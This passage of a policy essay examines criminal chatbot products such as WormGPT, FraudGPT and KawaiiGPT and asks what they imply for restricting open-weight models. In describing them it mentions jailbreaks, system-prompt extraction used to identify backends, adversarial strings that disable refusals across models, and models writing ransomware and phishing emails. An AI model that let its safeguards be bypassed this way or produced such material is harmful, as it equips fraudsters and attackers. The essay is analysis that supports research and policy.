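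The closed models were also generally better. Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 beat the open models Pygmalion and Luna at writing malicious code and creating phishing sites. The gap was smaller for emails. FreedomGPT, the only service built on an open model, never produced a working phishing site, but 87% of its emails passed a standard readability test. A seller who only wanted fluent English could have used an open model in 2023.

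Sellers who relied on OpenAI could lose their product if the company withdrew a model. Evil-GPT, WolfGPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired the two Davinci models on 4 January 2024. OpenAI retired them because they were old, not to stop criminals, and a seller could have rewritten a wrapper to use a newer model. Still, FreedomGPT faced no such deadline because it ran on a downloadable model. Central control also depends on enforcement. XXXGPT's demonstration stayed on Poe from July 2023 to March 2024, although it broke the site's rules.

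Some of the same researchers later studied open models directly. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced how models on Hugging Face derive from one another and identified 11,598 that lacked safeguards. All 84 that they checked by hand were uncensored. Download counts are a poor measure of criminal use, because the most popular of these models, with over 19 million downloads, was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose model that its developer had released without moderation. Of 188 AI applications listed in web directories, 52 used uncensored open models, and erotic role-play was a prominent use. The researchers also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, where experienced users gave newcomers instructions and scripts for building their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT. A study of products for sale would miss the people who follow such instructions.

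### Later products called WormGPT

By 2025 several unrelated sellers were using the WormGPT name. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025), a report for the security company Cato Networks, examined two products advertised on BreachForums, one in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Simonovich gained access to both through Telegram and asked each for a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows computer. Both complied. He did not measure how good the results were.

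Simonovich identified the backends by getting the chatbots to reveal their sellers' hidden instructions. The February product's instructions mentioned Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Simonovich concluded that the product was a wrapper around xAI's own service, so this case involved a closed model. The October product's instructions mentioned Mixtral, whose weights the French company Mistral AI publishes. The chatbot also gave technical details that matched Mixtral's design, and Simonovich had "high confidence" in the identification.

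Chatbots are often wrong about themselves, and another model could have repeated Mixtral's published specifications. The instructions are better evidence, since the seller had presumably written them for the model he was using. xAI and Mistral did not answer a reporter's questions about the findings for CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. Even if the October product ran on Mixtral, the seller could have used the model without downloading it. Simonovich thought someone had probably also fine-tuned it on criminal material, but he presented no direct evidence.

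Forescout found more WormGPTs between February and April 2025, when it was testing whether AI models could find and exploit software flaws. It lists three Telegram bots of that name as running on Grok, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, all closed models. The GPT-4o version produced a working attack on the easier of two practice programs after four attempts, then failed on the harder one. Seven of the 23 underground products Forescout collected appeared abandoned, although some had sold "lifetime access" for up to $300.

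Unit 42 could not identify the model behind WormGPT 4, which went on sale around 27 September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. Its developers would neither confirm nor deny that they had trained their own model. The researchers asked WormGPT 4 for a program to lock all the PDF files on a Windows computer. It produced one that they called functional, and it also wrote a ransom note. The product's Telegram channel had 571 subscribers, but it is not known how many had paid.

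The same report covers KawaiiGPT, a free tool that appeared in July 2025. It wrote a ransom note, a phishing email posing as a bank, and simple scripts for moving between computers on a network and for stealing saved emails. Unit 42 described some of this code as rudimentary. The tool's creator claimed more than 500 registered users and presented it as a custom model. Unit 42 did not establish whether the model was custom, but its researchers had the tool running in under five minutes, which suggests a wrapper around existing models. This fits Trend Micro's finding that KawaiiGPT relies on a mixture of closed and open-weight models.

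In Forescout's early 2025 tests, none of the 16 open models gave a fully correct answer to any task, while the 17 closed, commercial models did best. When Forescout repeated the tests in 2026, every model could find flaws and half could produce working attacks unaided, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. The failures that researchers recorded in 2023 and 2025 therefore don't show what a criminal can get from a model now.

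Newer evidence comes from chat histories and coding sessions that hackers accidentally left exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reported on a Talos study of these records in August 2026. Hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models to write malware and look for vulnerabilities, and they got past the safeguards easily. One had used AI to build a chatbot for cheating cryptocurrency users. But many of the logs came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so one would expect to find closed models.

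## What the episode implies for restricting open weights

People who cite WormGPT against open weights argue that criminals built a fraud tool on a freely downloadable model, and that the model's developer could not see what they did with it or take it back. They expect criminals to do the same with stronger models and cause more harm. They conclude that developers should keep the most capable models closed, or that governments should make them do so.

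### Who makes the argument

Few named authors explicitly rest the argument for restricting open weights on WormGPT or FraudGPT. Charles Owen-Jackson comes close in an IBM article, *Open source, open risks*, which warns that "Rogue AIs like FraudGPT and WormGPT are widely available on dark web markets". Owen-Jackson adds that both are based on an open-source model. The claim about WormGPT comes from its seller, and nobody has shown that FraudGPT is based on one. Big Think repeated another weak claim more than two years after FraudGPT's launch, presenting the seller's figure of 3,000 sales as a count of paying subscribers. The same article concedes that it is unclear how much damage, "if any", WormGPT's users did.

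The main policy papers barely use the two products as evidence. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argues that some future models will be too dangerous to release. It cites Kelley's report on WormGPT once, without naming the product, as evidence that malicious AI tools and jailbreaks are spreading among criminals. Criminals use jailbreaks mainly on closed models, so the citation hardly bears on open release. The paper is mainly concerned with models that could help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. It accepts that open release had brought substantial net benefits up to then.

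*How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (Harris, 2023) called for a pause in new open releases and mentioned neither WormGPT nor FraudGPT. One of its examples was GPT-4chan, which its creator made by training an EleutherAI model to produce hate speech. Hugging Face removed it after more than 1,500 downloads, but copies stayed available elsewhere. GPT-4chan illustrates the second step better than WormGPT does, because WormGPT's customers rented access to a service that its seller later shut down.

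In early 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for views on open weights and received more than 300 comments (NTIA, 2024). One came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2024) said its answers would mainly concern powerful autonomous systems and the loss of human control over them, a very different concern from invoice fraud.

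The first step of the argument is plausible but depends on a seller's claim. The second is true of any open-weight model, regardless of the WormGPT case. Most of the disagreement is about the third, particularly how much harm criminals would do even if open weights were restricted.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models, web searches and other tools:

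marginal risk = harm with the release − harm without it

To estimate the marginal risk of an open model, a researcher has to describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then show what the model adds. The researcher should also consider how defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete, though they stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. The cybersecurity study they examined, by Seger and colleagues, gave no evidence that they could find of open models contributing to real incidents by helping people write malware. They also cited an article about FraudGPT, noting sceptically that it was "unclear if these products rely on open FMs" (foundation models).

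Several of Kapoor's co-authors worked for EleutherAI, Meta or Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. However, their method does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open models used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, developers of closed models could have enforced limits on such images, and there were identifiable victims. Nobody has assembled comparable evidence for WormGPT.

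How much withholding an open model reduces fraud depends on what fraudsters can use instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 fraudsters would use a new open model if its developer released it. The developer withholds it, so 160 try a closed model and 40 go without a chatbot. The closed model's developer blocks some of the 160. Half of all those left without a chatbot give up fraud, and half write their own emails.

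| Invented case | Use a closed model | Use an older open model | Have no chatbot | Give up on fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed developers block 25% | 120 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Closed developers block 75% | 40 | 0 | 160 | 80 |
| They block 75%, and three-quarters of those without a chatbot download an older open model | 40 | 120 | 40 | 20 |

Withholding the model stops twice as many fraudsters in the second case as in the first, because they have no alternative. This supports one of the best replies to the sceptics, that better guardrails on closed models lead criminals to use open ones instead. According to Scientific American, this had already happened by June 2023, with criminals downloading GPT-J because their jailbreaks were failing. The timing is doubtful, since ChatGPT was still easy to jailbreak that summer and most of the criminal services with a known backend ran on OpenAI's models.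 The first case therefore looks closer to the situation in 2023. Cambridge researchers found complaints about short-lived jailbreaks from late 2024, which suggest a move towards the second.

The third case shows why a restriction may achieve less than its supporters hope, since it applies only to new releases and older models remain available. How much this matters depends on the crime. An older model may be good enough to write a phishing email but useless for breaking into a well-defended network.

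Supporters of restriction also point out that a closed developer can withdraw access, and three criminal services did stop when OpenAI retired old models. Harris accepts that people jailbreak closed models but argues that developers can fix the weaknesses as they are found. Open models can make those fixes harder. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that disabled refusals. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. The invented example omits this effect, so it may understate what an open release adds.

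Private use leaves few traces, so a lack of documented cases is also weak evidence that open models are safe. That doesn't make WormGPT evidence of hidden harm, and it doesn't settle who should have to prove their case. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the risks first, because a release can't be undone. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence before governments impose heavy burdens on open developers, but they concede that their framework does not weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Waiting for documented victims would be a poor rule for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, but it is much more reasonable for fraudulent emails, which criminals could already write without these models and which companies can partly defend against.

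### Whether actual rules would have covered GPT-J

Regulators have mostly used the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it might be. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications), and gives its developer extra duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations and defined the models of concern as having at least tens of billions of parameters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Neither the act nor the order banned the release of weights.

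By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For GPT-J's six billion parameters and 402 billion tokens, that gives:

6 × (6 × 10⁹) × (4.02 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.45 × 10²² operations

The European compute threshold is about 700 times the amount used to train GPT-J, and the American one is about 7,000 times that amount. GPT-J also had too few parameters to meet the American definition.

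Harris suggested a stricter list that would count a model as higher risk if it met any one of several criteria. GPT-J falls below his limits of 10²⁶ operations and 10 billion parameters, but comes closer to his limit of $100,000 in training costs. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, and it needed nearly 60 times as much computation as GPT-J. At the same prices, GPT-J would have cost roughly $30,000 to $60,000, though computing was more expensive in 2021.

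A threshold low enough to include GPT-J would also have included every version of Llama 2. It would have had to take effect by June 2021, two years before WormGPT, because nobody could recall the weights once they were released. Supporters of the thresholds can fairly answer that a weak model from 2021 is a poor guide to today's models and that the rules target worse dangers than fraud, but those same points mean that WormGPT is not evidence for the rules.

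### Stronger open models

In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* advised the government to monitor open models for the time being rather than restrict them. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, had said during the consultation that the important thing was to measure "marginal or differential risks", according to CDO Magazine's *NTIA Seeks Feedback on Risks and Benefits of Open Weight AI Models*. The order that commissioned the report was revoked six months after its publication.

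OpenAI applied much the same reasoning to its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could before its release. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

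The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell short of OpenAI's "High" capability level in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have slightly increased what people could do in biology. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say these results contributed to the decision to release.

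This is a much better test than pointing to WormGPT, because it examines what a determined attacker could do with the particular model. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and a comparison with existing open models can justify a long series of releases that each add only a little. The tests also measured capability in biology and hacking, so they provide almost no evidence about fraud.

Open models have since become far more capable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison of open and closed models by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The tests included a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20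 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months before it. The network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

Refusals made little difference. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, occasionally declined a task, AISI asked again. A full attempt at the network attack cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's model and about $85 with Opus 4.5.

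The research group Epoch AI, which uses different tests, estimated on 16 October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment from later that month in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

The gap of about half a year between the best closed models and open ones gives defenders some time to use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The gap matters much less for the crime that made WormGPT famous, because open models could already write fluent emails in 2023 and restricting future releases will not remove those models.

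The attacks documented in 2025 and 2026 involved both closed and open-weight models. The suspected Chinese spies used Claude, a closed model. The malware linked to APT28 used an open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face, which could in principle have cut off access. Kapoor and colleagues had noted that developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with such hosts. Neither case shows attackers running a downloaded model on their own machines, where no host could cut off their access.

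### Proposals in late 2026

The debate in the United States is now mostly about Chinese models. In July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration was considering limits on open weights, technology companies published a letter against premature restrictions. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that Nvidia organised the letter and that OpenAI and Google joined days later. Anthropic did not sign, though it said it also opposed a ban. Masnick accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models useful. All of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, competes with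 open models.

Supporters of restriction have proposed restrictions narrower than a ban. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* sets out a tiered system in which more capable models would face stricter conditions before release. Developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Such a system would fit the concern about dangerous future models quite well, but it would almost certainly have put GPT-J in the lowest tier.

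Any American rule also has limited reach because, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most of the capable open models are Chinese. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour, which would legally protect developers who meet set conditions. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right points. Licensing could also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build in free-speech protections regardless.

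China could restrict its own developers, and observers have predicted for more than a year that it will. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that open-weight releases have continued. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI as well as security and control. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance these aims.
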